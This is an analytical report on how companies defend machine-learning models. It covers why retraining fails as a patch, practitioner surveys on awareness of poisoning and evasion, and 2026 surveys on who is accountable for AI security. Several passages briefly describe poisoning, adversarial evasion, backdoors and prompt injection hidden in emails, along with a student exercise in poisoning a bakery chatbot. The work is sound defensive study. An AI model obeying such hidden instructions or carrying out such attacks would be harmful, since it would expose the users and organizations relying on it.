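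Responders then investigate the cause. On an infected computer, they know broadly which files and records to collect. For a model, the evidence might be in the training data, the model file, the queries, the hardware or the surrounding software. A company that rents its model may have little of this evidence because the provider holds it. Keeping and sharing the evidence is an organizational problem, but interpreting it is technically hard. A harmful answer comes from many parameters shaped by many examples, so researchers often can't isolate the cause. It is also unclear how investigators would identify the attacker. Normally they compare the attacker's tools, servers and methods with those of known groups, but someone who fools a model may have used only an ordinary account.

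### Why retraining is not a patch

Patching works well for software because many flaws are in one particular place in the code. A programmer could correct the one line that Code Red exploited without changing the rest of the program. Microsoft could then send every customer the same update, and security staff could check version numbers to see who had installed it. Microsoft began releasing fixes on a regular schedule in 2003, with the first "Patch Tuesday", according to its *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022).

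Software patches fail too, if customers don't install them, but those customers at least have a fix available. The Slammer worm of 2003 exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier, and still reached 90 per cent of vulnerable servers in ten minutes, according to Threatpost's *Slammed And Blasted A Decade Ago, Microsoft Got Serious About Security*.

A model rarely has one faulty part to correct. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes an attempt to train away a weakness in an image classifier. The designers of a competition's winning entry trained it further on more than a billion images, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 79 to 62 per cent. Attackers could still fool it more than half the time, and few companies would install a software patch that made a product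 so much worse and only partly fixed the flaw.

Retraining may also replace one weakness with another. Lohn and Hoffman give the example of a defence that makes it harder to hide a tank from a classifier but easier to make the classifier detect tanks where there are none. The old weakness may also remain, since adversarial examples made for one model often fool another, and Siva Kumar and colleagues knew of no clear way to confirm that it was gone. If the old adversarial examples fail on the new model, an engineer learns only that those examples no longer work, whereas a programmer who corrects a buffer overrun can check the fix by running the old attack again.

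Large models are expensive to retrain. OpenAI found a bug in how it had cleaned the dataset for its language model GPT-3, but decided that it wasn't serious enough to justify retraining, which would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. The bug was not a security flaw, so the case shows only that cost can stop a company from correcting a known error. Models that adapt to their users are also harder to track and update. If the face recognition model on each phone has adapted to its owner, a version number no longer identifies which phones are vulnerable, and one update may not suit them all.

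How much this matters depends on the attack. If engineers know which emails poisoned a spam filter, they can remove them and retrain, or go back to last month's model. That is slower than a patch but may well solve the problem. Evasion is harder to fix because an earlier version is likely to have similar weaknesses. Engineers can add a rule outside the filter that blocks a phrase spammers are using, but the spammers can choose another. In some cases the only quick response is to withdraw the model, as Microsoft did with Tay. According to AI News, Microsoft's backdoor scanner can find a backdoor but can't repair the model, so the usual response is to discard the model. A company can't easily withdraw a model already installed on customers' devices.

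When no patch exists, security staff can still use a mitigation, which makes a flaw harder to exploit or less harmful, rather than a fix, which removes it. Spring and colleagues apply this distinction to a T-shirt pattern that prevents some image models from detecting the person wearing it. At a guarded site, managers could require a uniform. Engineers could switch to infrared cameras, since a pattern that misleads a heat sensor is harder to make than a printed shirt. Neither measure changes the original model, and the uniform requires no machine learning.

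The lack of a dependable patch is a technical gap that creates organizational work. Lohn and Hoffman expect responsibility to shift from suppliers to users and their security teams, who will have to decide how much accuracy to give up and which mitigations to use. Many of the analysts in the 2020 interviews assumed the opposite and left robustness to the makers of toolkits and online services. The decision needs both teams, because the machine learning team can measure the loss of accuracy and the security team can judge whether an attack is likely.

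Microsoft (2026) has since acknowledged in *Microsoft SDL* that its original process doesn't fit AI, because model updates and new tools outpace its traditional reviews and ordinary threat models don't account for prompt injection and poisoning. It announced new guidance in six areas: threat modelling, monitoring of AI systems, protection of their memory, AI agents' identity and permissions, model release and management, and safe shutdown. Patching is not one of the six, although the guidance on managing models may include updates.

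## Why machine learning teams leave their models undefended

A machine learning team may leave a model undefended even though it knows the model's data and design better than anyone else in the company. To protect an email filter, for example, engineers must have heard of an attack, realize that it could work on their filter, see defending against it as part of their job, and find the time and money to do so. Researchers who surveyed and interviewed practitioners found people who had stopped at each of these steps.

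### People who had not heard of the attacks

*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) surveyed practitioners online between July and October 2020. Of the 1,471 people who opened the survey, 94 finished it, and excluding students left 83. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) correctly gives the figure as 83, but Kakkad and colleagues mistakenly write that the team interviewed 72 people. The participants filled in a questionnaire and were not interviewed.

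The questionnaire covered poisoning, evasion, model inversion and impersonation, in which an attacker causes a model to misidentify them as someone else. It briefly explained each attack so that respondents would not mark one as unknown just because they didn't recognize its name. Even so, 24 per cent of respondents had never heard of any of the four.

About 65 per cent of respondents rated the security of their models as important or very important, but they knew hardly any more about it than the others did. The correlation between rated importance and knowledge was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Boenisch and colleagues suspect that some respondents gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted, because the survey's introduction announced its topic. The announcement and the lack of payment probably also attracted people already interested in security. If so,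 the share of all practitioners who had never heard of the attacks was higher than the survey's 24 per cent.

The survey's title comes from a practitioner who explained the lack of defenses by saying the systems were for research and not for production. That is a fair excuse, and it may have applied to many other respondents. Of the 83 respondents, 48 used machine learning in academic research and 38 in industry, with some choosing both. The survey therefore describes machine learning practitioners in general better than it describes company teams.

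The researchers also gave each person an awareness score, based on familiarity with the four attacks and nine protective methods. Scores ranged from 0 for the least-informed person to 1 for the best-informed, with a median of 0.39. Years of work in machine learning correlated most strongly with the score, but the correlation was only 0.36, so experience accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation. The level of a person's degree and the size of their company made no significant difference. The score is an imperfect measure of knowledge about attacks because it includes several privacy techniques, such as computing on encrypted data, and leaves out adversarial training. The researchers excluded that method because answers about it did not correlate closely enough with the rest.

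To avoid announcing their topic, Mink and colleagues advertised their interviews as paid work on the freelancing site Upwork, at $89 for 90 minutes, without mentioning security. They began each interview by asking about the person's background and current project, to see whether security would come up without a prompt. The 21 interviewees' work included valuing houses, forecasting sales, transcribing conference calls and analysing military data. Nearly half did not know of adversarial machine learning, and only one had ever implemented a defence against it. Some confused the subject with generative adversarial networks, a way of training two models against each other that does not involve attackers.

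More new work in machine learning comes out than anyone can read, so practitioners mostly learn what a project, an employer or a degree requires. Hardly any of the requirements described in the interviews included attacks on models, which may explain why so many practitioners were unfamiliar with the subject. Company security training covered passwords and phishing. A few people had taken specialized security courses to satisfy clients or regulators, but those did not cover models either. One data engineer told the researchers, "I consider computer science and cybersecurity completely separate fields."

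Colleagues were no more help in learning about attacks on models. Several companies ran lunchtime talks or coding competitions to spread knowledge between teams, but nobody remembered one that covered these attacks or included security staff. Several people had heard of the attacks only by chance, from a podcast or on Reddit. Those who tried to learn more found mainly research papers, which assumed too much knowledge and rarely explained how to apply a result to a working product.

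Only one person, a data scientist who worked on military intelligence, recalled an assigned task that explicitly took attacks on models into account. This person was also the only one with expert colleagues to ask. Even so, the clients often did not ask for protection, and the team had to convince its data suppliers that the attacks were real.

### Mistaking what an attack requires

People who have heard of an attack may still misunderstand how it works. *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) examined this through interviews with 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 staff. Two large multinationals declined to take part after internal risk assessments. Each person drew their project's machine learning pipeline, from data to finished product, and marked where they saw threats. The interviewers then described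 evasion, poisoning and membership inference, and asked them to use another colour to add any that seemed relevant.

These interviewees knew machine learning well, averaging 6.6 correct answers out of 8 on a multiple-choice quiz where guessing would have given about 2.7. But a third of them did not mention attacks on models until the interviewers asked, and only one claimed to be familiar with any such attack.

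When they did discuss the attacks, many shifted to ordinary security concerns. One person started to consider evasion but then said that the attacker would have to know which access keys the company used. Another thought that membership inference required logging in to the company's computers, although an attacker can attempt it by sending the model ordinary queries. A third took "backdoor" to mean a malicious Python module. A fourth thought that an attacker would have to break through Google's cloud infrastructure to poison the data, even though the data came from users.

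Bieringer and colleagues checked whether people were using different terms for the same worries. Model stealing and code theft tended to come up together. But eleven people mentioned data breaches and only three mentioned membership inference, and the two topics overlapped in two interviews. The researchers concluded that people blurred the boundary between machine learning security and conventional security but didn't treat them as the same subject.

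People took it for granted that someone might steal a password, but 7 of the 15 doubted that anyone would have the motive or ability to attack their model. One of them, who worked in medicine, could not see what anyone would gain from fooling it. Nine believed that something they already had in place would work as a defence. Some may have been right, because several companies had a person check the model's outputs or retrained the model on difficult inputs. They did this to improve quality, but it can also make an attack harder.

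Mink and colleagues interviewed an engineer whose mistake had more serious consequences. The engineer's company let customers send inputs to its models over the internet and receive the answers. The engineer knew about adversarial examples but thought an attacker could use them only after getting deep into the company's internal servers and changing the data there. The engineer did not see much of a problem because that would be difficult.

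An attacker needs only the access every customer has, which is the ability to send inputs and see the answers. Lowd and Meek had shown this for spam filters in 2005. The engineer wrongly assumed that the attacker had to be on the internal servers. If that had been true, it would have been sensible to ignore the attack, because an intruder there could do far worse things than fool a model.

A data science manager at a bank made a similar mistake about defence. The bank trained models on sensitive financial data and gave clients access to the models' outputs. The manager worried most about data breaches and trusted the security team to be the first line of defence. But a dishonest client with a valid account could query a model to extract information about its training data, and a security team watching for break-ins might mistake that client for an ordinary customer.

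Both mistakes come from applying the rule of keeping attackers out of the system, which works well for ordinary software. They are also easy to make. When the interviewers explained the attacks with examples, several people formed the same misconceptions, and it took a detailed discussion to correct them.

### Tests and monitoring designed for ordinary errors

Few of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed were collecting evidence that could show them whether they had misjudged an attack. Only one had tested a model for adversarial weaknesses before an attack or an outside request made it necessary. Some worked with security teams that ran penetration tests, but those tests covered the servers and data connections around the model rather than the model itself.

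Several people tried to break their own models. One data scientist offered colleagues a treat if they could find an input that made the model fail. This resembles red teaming and may well find weaknesses. But testers at these companies mostly tried inputs an honest user might send by mistake, such as negative numbers, very large numbers, unusual formats or complicated sentences. Such tests are unlikely to find an input an attacker has optimized over hundreds of attempts.

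None of the 21 practitioners monitored deployed models for attacks. Those who did monitor their models looked for falling performance. One engineer's team compared recent data with data from a month earlier to check for changes, and a speech recognition researcher waited for clients to report errors. These methods could reveal crude poisoning and perhaps model stealing.

Evasion is hard to detect by tracking a model's overall accuracy. Suppose an email filter handles a million messages a day, classifies 99.9 per cent of them correctly and makes 1,000 mistakes. If a spammer gets 50 specially written messages past it, mistakes rise to 1,050 and accuracy falls to 99.895 per cent. A team is unlikely to investigate such a small change, even if those 50 messages carried malware to the finance department.

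The lack of monitoring then makes the threat look smaller. Bieringer and colleagues interviewed someone who worked on a product that let users upload images. This person knew that users might upload harmful images but was not concerned about poisoning, because the company had not observed much of it. That reasoning works only if the company would notice an attack, since otherwise it would observe little poisoning whether or not anyone was attacking.

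Another interviewee in the same study, who worked in cybersecurity, had seen many cases of criminals exploiting gaps in AI systems to commit partly automated fraud. The criminals had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning, and the interviewee had not seen anyone use the systematic methods in the research literature. A team that looked only for those methods could miss this kind of fraud.

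### A job that belongs to someone else

An engineer who understands a threat may still leave it to another team. In the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, most respondents said that they, a group or a designated expert took care of model security where they worked. But some respondents, at both large and small companies, answered "nobody". The researchers found no significant relationship between a company's size and who was responsible, but with 83 people spread over nine size categories, they could easily have missed one.

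Four of the 15 people in the study by Bieringer and colleagues said that someone else was responsible for dealing with attacks on models. One called it a concern for other teams, and another thought the weak point was the client. People interviewed by Mink and colleagues also assigned the problem to others, including a security programmer, the web developers, the IT department and the company's owner, without knowing whether those people understood machine learning. Only one interviewee worked somewhere with a dedicated team for attacks on models.

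Some people with no assigned duty acted on their own sense of responsibility, like the software engineer who removed private information from a dataset without being asked. Others did only what their role required. A company that relies on employees taking the initiative may have well-protected models for a while, but it can lose that protection when those employees change jobs.

Machine learning staff leave security to specialists, who may not know that the job has been left to them. The manager at the bank, who trusted the security team to stop attacks, also described that team as "relatively isolated" and said that the two had never worked on a project together. The manager therefore had little basis for believing that the security team was protecting the models. Many of the security analysts whom Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed in 2020, meanwhile, assumed that the makers of machine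 learning toolkits had taken care of these attacks. The two studies covered different companies, so they do not show that both assumptions exist within a single company. If they did, each team could believe that the models were safe while nobody was protecting them.

The machine learning staff were also isolated from one another. Several data scientists did not know how their company gathered or processed the data they used, and one data engineer knew little about the models that used the data. A data scientist who summarized contracts received data from the client and trained on it with little processing. Several people considered their data safe because it came from inside the company, although they did not know whether anyone had checked it.

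Dividing the work between data scientists and data engineers makes poisoning harder to catch. A data scientist who assumes that the data engineers have checked the data has no reason to look for poisoned examples, and data engineers who don't know what the model will do can't easily tell which examples would be harmful. Neither group has enough information to write a realistic threat model for the whole pipeline. Mink and colleagues suggest appointing security champions, members of the machine learning team who promote security within it, but they stress that any solution must assign responsibility clearly.

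### Competition with other work

Someone who has the knowledge to defend a model and is assigned to do it still needs time and money. One engineer told Mink and colleagues that short project schedules left "no time nor energy to develop security defenses". Another said nobody had set aside time to learn about the attacks. The data scientist in military intelligence, whose team did take the threat seriously, estimated that a proper defence would need three or four very expensive specialists and cost millions of dollars a year.

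Lower accuracy was also an obstacle, though opinions differed on how serious it was. An analyst who had worked on financial models thought a bank would refuse any loss of accuracy and that the security staff, not the modellers, should adapt. The engineer with the short schedules thought customers would accept lower accuracy if an attack could make the whole project collapse. So people's willingness to give up accuracy for a defence seems to depend on how likely they think an attack is, and the people in these studies had little information about that.

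Companies also set goals for performance more often than for security. When Bieringer and colleagues asked what was on each company's checklist for its models, 13 of the 14 people who answered named performance and 6 named security. Most of these were young companies, which often have to show that a product works before anyone will buy it.

Defending a model also seems like more work when nobody knows where to find a defence. None of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed knew of any tool for defending models, although free ones existed. Many said they would start by looking for a ready-made Python package or a function on the cloud service they already used. One engineer had found that reproducing the results of research papers was never straightforward. If popular libraries included defences, engineers could at least try them without first turning a paper into working software.

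The survey by Boenisch and colleagues fits this account. Up to half of its respondents had used general measures that they would have needed anyway, such as access control and data cleaning. Far fewer had used methods designed to protect models, such as adversarial training, or had any experience with the software libraries that implement them.

When a team weighs a defence against its other work, the drawbacks are much easier to see than the benefits. An engineer can measure a loss of accuracy the same afternoon, and a manager will notice a missed deadline, but nobody is monitoring for the attacks that the defence would reduce. Teams therefore tend to decide against the defence, even in companies where the threat is serious, although that decision is not necessarily wrong.

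### What the interviews can say about causes

The interviews by Mink and colleagues suggest that knowing about attacks is not enough to make teams defend against them. Just over half of the 21 people interviewed knew something about adversarial machine learning, but only one had implemented a defence. Much of that knowledge was shallow or wrong, so better information might have changed some decisions, but these people would still have faced the problems of assignment, time and cost.

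Engineers may also know little about model security partly because their companies never assign it to them. If practitioners learn mainly what their work requires, they have little reason to learn about it otherwise. The military team is consistent with this explanation, since it had constant attackers, explicit tasks and expert colleagues. But it is only one case, and it differed from the other teams in too many ways to show which of these mattered most.

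Interviews are good evidence that an obstacle exists and of how people reason about it. A questionnaire with a box for "aware of evasion" would have counted the engineer with the backend theory as informed, and only a conversation could reveal the mistake. Interviews are much weaker evidence of how common an obstacle is. Mink and colleagues deliberately did not try to measure this, and sought a varied group rather than a representative one. Their interviewees were 27 on average, and only 12 of the 21 had full-time jobs at the time. Freelancers may be cut off from a client's security team just because they are freelancers.

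Neither Mink and colleagues nor Bieringer and colleagues interviewed security staff at their participants' companies, who might have been protecting the models without the machine learning team knowing. People's explanations for what they have not done are also not always the real reasons. An engineer may blame a deadline when the project would have had no defence even with twice the time. None of these studies compared similar teams with and without a given obstacle, or followed teams through a change in it, so they cannot show whether removing the obstacle leads to better protection.

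Much of this evidence is also older than its publication dates suggest. Boenisch and colleagues collected theirs in 2020. Bieringer and colleagues write that they held their interviews between April and July 2019, but that year must be wrong, because they also write that the COVID-19 pandemic forced them to work remotely. The year was more likely 2021, since they looked for companies on a *Forbes* list published in April 2021. Mink and colleagues interviewed people with experience in predictive models, who mostly classified things or forecast numbers. Most of the evidence therefore predates the wide use of large language models in companies' products.

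*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) reviews research on machine learning security and concludes that awareness among practitioners is generally low. That conclusion draws partly on figures from the 2020 survey of 83 people, which is also the paper's source for stating that universities teach little about the subject. Counting both publications as separate evidence would therefore count the same people twice.

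The findings about deadlines and assigning responsibility probably carry over to language models. The belief that an attacker must first break into the backend may be less common among people who build chatbots, since users type directly into the model. But they might make a similar mistake by overlooking instructions hidden in a webpage or email that the model reads. These studies did not cover prompt injection, so they can't confirm either possibility.

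### A security background and security training

A company whose machine learning staff don't think about attackers might try to change this by hiring people with a background in security or by training its existing staff. Kakkad and colleagues looked at both possibilities in a survey of twelve people, some recruited at a Women in Cybersecurity conference in March 2023 and the rest through an alumni network of the researchers' university. They linked concern about attacks to a background in security and to education in privacy, but not to a background in machine learning.

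The tables in the paper's appendix do not support these conclusions. The researchers use "concern" to mean how relevant people thought security was to machine learning. Only one of the seven people with a security education chose "extremely relevant", compared with three of the five without one. All seven chose at least "moderately relevant", but so did four of the other five.

There is also a mistake in the statistics. The researchers used Fisher's exact test, which measures how often chance alone would produce a pattern at least as unusual as the one in the data. To calculate this, one adds the probability of the observed table to the probabilities of all other possible tables that are no more likely. Kakkad and colleagues stopped after the observed table, which makes the results look more significant than they are. The full calculation changes them considerably:

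| Background | Value in the paper | Full Fisher's test |
|---|---|---|
| Security experience | 0.017 | 0.80 |
| Security education | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Privacy education | 0.001 | 0.73 |
| Machine learning education | 0.056 | 0.07 |

None of the corrected values is below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. The figure for privacy education is also miscalculated, since the paper's own formula gives 0.177. The appendix labels the machine learning table with the wrong question number, which makes that row less certain than the others. But if the label is the only problem, the results for security education and machine learning education are almost identical. It remains plausible that people trained in security worry more about attacks, but this survey provides no good evidence of it.

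Kakkad and colleagues tried training people with capture-the-flag exercises, in which players solve a security puzzle to reveal hidden text called the flag. These exercises are popular for teaching ordinary security, but none of the twelve professionals had mentioned using them to learn about attacks on models. The researchers built two exercises around a fictional bakery and gave 15 Carnegie Mellon University students 15 minutes for each.

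In the first exercise, students typed sentences into a program that sorted them by product and retrained itself after every input. They won when the program was more than 80 per cent confident about each of six test sentences. This showed how users can change a model that keeps learning, although the students were improving the model rather than attacking it. In the second, they had to poison a bakery's sales chatbot with misleading messages until it mistook the best-selling cookie for something else. They had access to the training data and a description of the system. Twelve of the 15 students solved the first exercise and nobody solved the second, although about half said they had enough time for it.

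After the exercises, more of the students recognized a connection between machine learning and security, and more thought such exercises were a good way to learn about machine learning. These results are encouraging, but they measure only the students' opinions. The researchers did not test what the students had learned, compare the exercises with a lecture, or check whether anyone later defended a model. They had advertised for security enthusiasts, and ten of the students specialized in information security and only two in artificial intelligence, so the results are weak evidence of how a machine learning team would respond. The one exercise that involved a real attack was too hard for all the students.

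Other studies suggest what useful training would contain. Only 30 per cent of the people surveyed by Boenisch and colleagues had learned about the security and privacy of machine learning at university, while nearly three-quarters mentioned learning about it through practice. People with higher degrees did not have higher awareness scores, but most degrees probably didn't include a security course, so this doesn't show that such courses fail. Mink and colleagues found three people who had encountered the subject at university, all in master's programmes. Two had taken courses that mostly involved reading research papers. All three could name at least one threat to a real system, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms.

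Mink and colleagues recommend teaching adversarial machine learning in introductory courses, with practical examples and equal attention to attack and defence. Their interviews suggest that definitions alone would not be enough, since participants misunderstood the definitions until they had talked them through. A company could instead give its engineers an ordinary customer account and ask them to fool their own model. Anyone who succeeded would know that an attacker does not need backend access.

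Engineers would still need a reason to take the training. The interviewees took security courses when an employer, client or regulator required it, and Mink and colleagues knew of no model-defense certificate that a client could have asked for. Unless a company makes someone responsible for requiring the training, its engineers will probably keep learning about these attacks by chance.

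## Who is accountable for AI security inside companies

By 2026 many large companies had given someone a title that covers AI security. IANS, which sells security research and advice, and the executive search firm Artico Search surveyed CISOs for their *2026 Security Organizational Design Report*, published in October. Of the companies with annual revenue of $10 billion or more, 65 per cent had a head of AI security, with 18 per cent making it a dedicated post and 47 per cent combining it with another leadership job. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) describes the head of AI security as a security leader responsible for AI risk.

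Press accounts disagree about smaller companies. *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* (Coker, 2026) reports that 9 per cent of companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion had the position, as did 6 per cent of those below $1 billion. Hinton also gives 6 per cent for the smallest companies, but as the share with a dedicated post, and adds that another 38 per cent combined the role with another job. Hinton is more likely to be right, because that account separates the two arrangements and draws on an interview with IANS's research director. If so, the 9 per cent probably also counts only dedicated posts, and 44 per cent of the smallest companies had a head of AI security of some kind, which puts them much closer to the largest companies than Coker's figures suggest.

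Coker also quotes the researchers calling this one of the fastest emerging roles. That may be true, but they have no earlier figure to compare it with. IANS (2025) announced a previous edition of the survey in October 2025, but the questions about AI were new in 2026. The research director told Hinton that respondents mentioned this new role most often, which is evidence of interest more than of growth. Artico recruits security executives, so it benefits if companies decide they need another one.

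### Who answers for AI governance

A separate survey question covered which executive was accountable for AI governance, the company's rules and decisions about how it uses AI. The answer depended heavily on company size. The table shows the shares for the CISO and the chief information officer (CIO), who runs a company's information technology, with approximate numbers of companies in brackets.

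| Annual revenue | CISOs who answered | CISO accountable | CIO accountable | Dedicated head of AI security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | 26% (65) | 20% (50) | 6% (15) |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 11% (21) | 38% (73) | 9% (17) |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | 7% (5) | 18% (13) | 18% (13) |

At the 73 largest companies, the most common answer was a chief AI officer or head of AI, named by about 16 companies (22 per cent). That is only three more than named the CIO, and another sample could easily reverse the order. About 47 companies (65 per cent) had a head of AI security, 13 in a dedicated post and 34 in a combined one. Even if the companies were a random sample, the true share could be about 11 percentage points higher or lower than 65 per cent.

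The fall in the CISO's share from 26 to 7 per cent is too large to dismiss easily as chance. A small company may have nobody else to give the job to, while a very large one can afford a chief AI officer, but the survey didn't test this explanation.

About one in six companies had no single accountable executive. Hinton gives a range of 15 to 19 per cent across the three company sizes, and Coker gives 14 to 19 per cent. Both describe the same survey, so the most likely explanation for the difference is rounding. One percentage point is at most two or three companies in any row of the table, too few to affect the estimate.

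At the one company in six, two executives might share the job, or a committee might have it, so Hinton is wrong to conclude at the end of the article that nobody is accountable there. A board committee seems less likely, since only 21 per cent of the largest companies and 9 per cent of the others had fully set one up for AI ethics or responsible AI. Between 43 and 48 per cent had no plans for one.

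### Missing owners and missing controls

Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu surveyed over 300 people for their *AI Security Decisions Report* (September 2026). The survey was anonymous and open to anyone whose job included securing AI, according to the launch announcement carried by eNewsPF, so the respondents were self-selected. In *My Favorite Findings from the AI Security Decisions Report*, Zeltser (2026) writes that the CISO or central security leadership was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the organizations. One respondent in eight said that several leaders shared accountability with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organization hadn't yet established who was accountable.

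Those two groups together make up a quarter of the respondents, compared with about a sixth in the IANS and Artico survey. But the two surveys asked about different things, and some of Zeltser and Yu's respondents may have been too junior to know who made the decisions.

Zeltser and Yu also asked which AI assets had dedicated controls, meaning protections set up for that asset in particular. The least protected were three parts of AI agents, which are programs that use a model to choose their own steps and tools:

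- the orchestration layer, which connects the model to tools and data
- runtime data, which includes prompts, retrieved documents and the agent's memory
- the agent's identity, meaning the credentials that let it into other systems

Respondents most often named runtime data and agent identities as their top worry. Almost none named AI-generated code, although it was the asset that organizations most often had. Fewer than half of the organizations that had it also had a dedicated control for it.

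An asset without a dedicated control may still have some protection. Respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools they already owned, followed by features from AI and cloud providers, controls they had built themselves, and lastly products made specifically for AI security. Existing tools can probably do a lot to protect an agent's identity, since security teams have managed credentials for decades. They are less suited to protecting runtime data, where an attacker can hide instructions in an email the agent is allowed to read.

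In the survey, respondents whose organizations had not established who was accountable for AI security were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as those whose CISO was accountable. Zeltser infers that many of these organizations have not made a deliberate decision about securing AI, and that the organizations with controls are those that have.

That is plausible, but the result doesn't show that naming an owner leads to better protection. An organization that has only just started using AI, or that has a small security budget, may have neither an owner nor controls. Protection could also come first, if a company buys a product to protect its agents and then has to decide who will run it. And a respondent who is far from the decisions may not know who is accountable or which controls exist, so their answers could be mistaken for evidence of two problems at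 the organization.

The numbers are also small, since one in eight of 300 people is about 38. If 10 per cent of respondents with an accountable CISO reported no dedicated control, double that rate among the 38 would be about eight people instead of four. A stronger test would follow organizations from before they named an owner until some time afterwards, and compare them with similar organizations that named nobody.

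Zeltser and Yu have their own interest in the subject. They published the results on the website of the AI Defense Matrix, a grid of AI assets and defensive activities. The site also has a catalogue of security products, and Zeltser recommends both the grid and the catalogue to readers with gaps to fill. However, the finding that AI-specific products came last does little to promote the catalogue.

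### Leaders and practitioners

How well a company appears to manage AI risk can depend on who answers the survey. SANS, a security training organization, asked 57 senior security leaders and 536 practitioners how their organizations managed AI risk. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, Bromiley (2026) reports that 50 per cent of the leaders said they had a formal programme, compared with 36 per cent of the practitioners. Bromiley suggests that either the programmes exist mainly on paper or the two groups mean different things by "formal".

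Bromiley calls the gap a real difference in perception because both groups saw the same wording. But the leaders answered a separate survey, and Bromiley does not match them with practitioners at the same companies, so they may have worked at companies where formal programmes were more common. The size of the gap is also very uncertain because the survey included only 57 leaders. Even if both samples were random, the gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 28 points.

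Bromiley also reports that 44 per cent of the leaders said their organizations were in the early stages of writing AI governance policy, and concludes that some of them also claimed to have a formal programme. Muncaster (2026), in *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges*, repeats this. But the 44 per cent and the 50 per cent who claimed a formal programme add up to only 94 per cent, so the two groups need not overlap. The practitioners' answers to the same question add up to 101 per cent, which suggests that each person chose one option and that the extra point is due to rounding. If the leaders also chose one option each, none of them made both claims.

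Leaders and practitioners also had different concerns. Leaders most often named how well vendors' products worked and how vendors handled data (42 per cent each). Practitioners most often named understanding how AI tools reached their decisions (40 per cent), followed by the effectiveness of vendors' AI (38 per cent). Over the previous year, 63 per cent of leaders had shifted their priorities towards using AI for defence, while 16 per cent, or about nine people, had shifted towards protecting against attackers who use AI.

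According to the practitioners, 76 per cent of security teams had some role in governing their company's AI. The most common activity, at 30 per cent, was security assessments and penetration tests of AI, and 26 per cent worked with IT and data teams on secure deployment. These two activities come closest to combining security and machine learning knowledge. The shares for all the listed activities add up to 91 per cent, so respondents may have had to pick a main activity, and more teams may do each one than the figures show. But 63 per cent of practitioners said they lacked visibility into where their organizations used AI models and what those models exposed, which limits what security teams can assess.

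SANS sells training, including a course on penetration testing AI systems, and Bromiley concludes that companies should treat staff training as an immediate need. The security company Backslash sponsored the survey. These interests may have affected which questions SANS asked and which answers it emphasized, but they don't make the answers false.

O'Reilly, a technology publisher that also sells online training, surveyed 209 security professionals in September 2026, and Loukides (2026) presented the results in *The State of AI Security*. Markovic (2026), in *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge*, treats all respondents as a single group, so readers can't tell from that article whether leaders and practitioners disagree. The first question on O'Reilly's *Security & AI Practitioner Survey*, apparently the form that respondents filled in, is only whether cybersecurity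 is part of the person's job.

Data leaking through commercial AI tools was a main concern for 49 per cent of the security staff in the O'Reilly survey, as was staff trusting unchecked AI output. Only 11 per cent, about 23 people, were worried about prompt injection, which Loukides considers too few. The leading worry about AI agents was that they had excessive permissions or no obvious owner.

### Three jobs under one name

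Surveys of "AI security" and "AI governance" tend to merge three jobs that need different people. Governing employees' use of AI means, for instance, telling staff not to paste customer records into a chatbot. Securing AI products means controlling who can log in to an email assistant, which mailboxes it can open and who can change the software around it. Defending models against attack means checking training data for poisoned examples, or testing whether text hidden in an email can make the assistant forward private messages.

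A company can manage its employees' use of AI well without protecting its machine learning systems from attack. In O'Reilly's survey, nearly three-quarters of organizations had rules for AI use. Respondents reported widespread use of unapproved AI tools at 17 per cent of companies with a comprehensive policy, compared with 35 per cent of those with a basic one. Comprehensive policies may therefore reduce unapproved use, but they would not stop a spammer from poisoning the company's email filter.

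Most of the SANS survey covered how security teams use AI in their own work. It also asked practitioners which "AI-enabled attack techniques" they had observed, and 42 per cent chose adversarial attacks on AI models. This is weak evidence that attacks on models are common, because the list mixed attacks made with AI, such as machine-written phishing emails, with attacks made on AI, which don't require the attacker to use AI. Some respondents may have meant prompt injection against a chatbot, and others something quite different.

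The title "head of AI security" is ambiguous in the same way. One company's head might mostly approve chatbots for staff, while another's might run an AI red team. Both would count equally in the IANS and Artico percentages.

Testing is a better sign that a company is defending its models. IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence*, which promotes the firm's 2026 benchmark research and advisory products, reports that 66 per cent of CISOs had a dedicated AI policy but only 29 per cent of organizations had tested their AI security. IT Brief New Zealand specifies that this was adversarial testing. The same research found that 74 per cent of AI environments drew data from external sources, which is how hidden instructions often arrive. However, a test can be superficial, and providers may have already tested some of the products that their customers had not.

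The word "responsible" is similarly ambiguous. Splunk's *How CISOs Build Lasting Resilience in the AI Era* reports that 96 per cent of 650 CISOs were responsible for AI governance and risk management, whereas IANS and Artico found that between 7 and 26 per cent held primary accountability for AI governance. These findings can both be true, because nearly every CISO may do some of the work while somebody else is usually accountable for the result. Splunk also has a commercial interest in reporting that CISOs' duties are growing, because it sells them security software.

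### Blame without authority

Suppose a company makes its CISO accountable for the security of its email filter. The machine learning team controls the training data and decides when to retrain, and a product manager sets the filter's accuracy targets. Security analysts then find that a certain phrase gets malicious mail past the filter. The CISO can ask the machine learning team to retrain the model but can't order it to, and can't accept a loss of accuracy on the company's behalf. The CISO is accountable for the threat but lacks the authority to address it, so the company remains unprotected against it.

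This arrangement also encourages bad decisions. The product manager answers for lower accuracy but gets little of the blame for an attack, and so has reason to refuse a worthwhile defence. The CISO has the opposite incentive and may demand more protection than the filter is worth. A sensible decision requires someone who has to consider both accuracy and the risk of attack.

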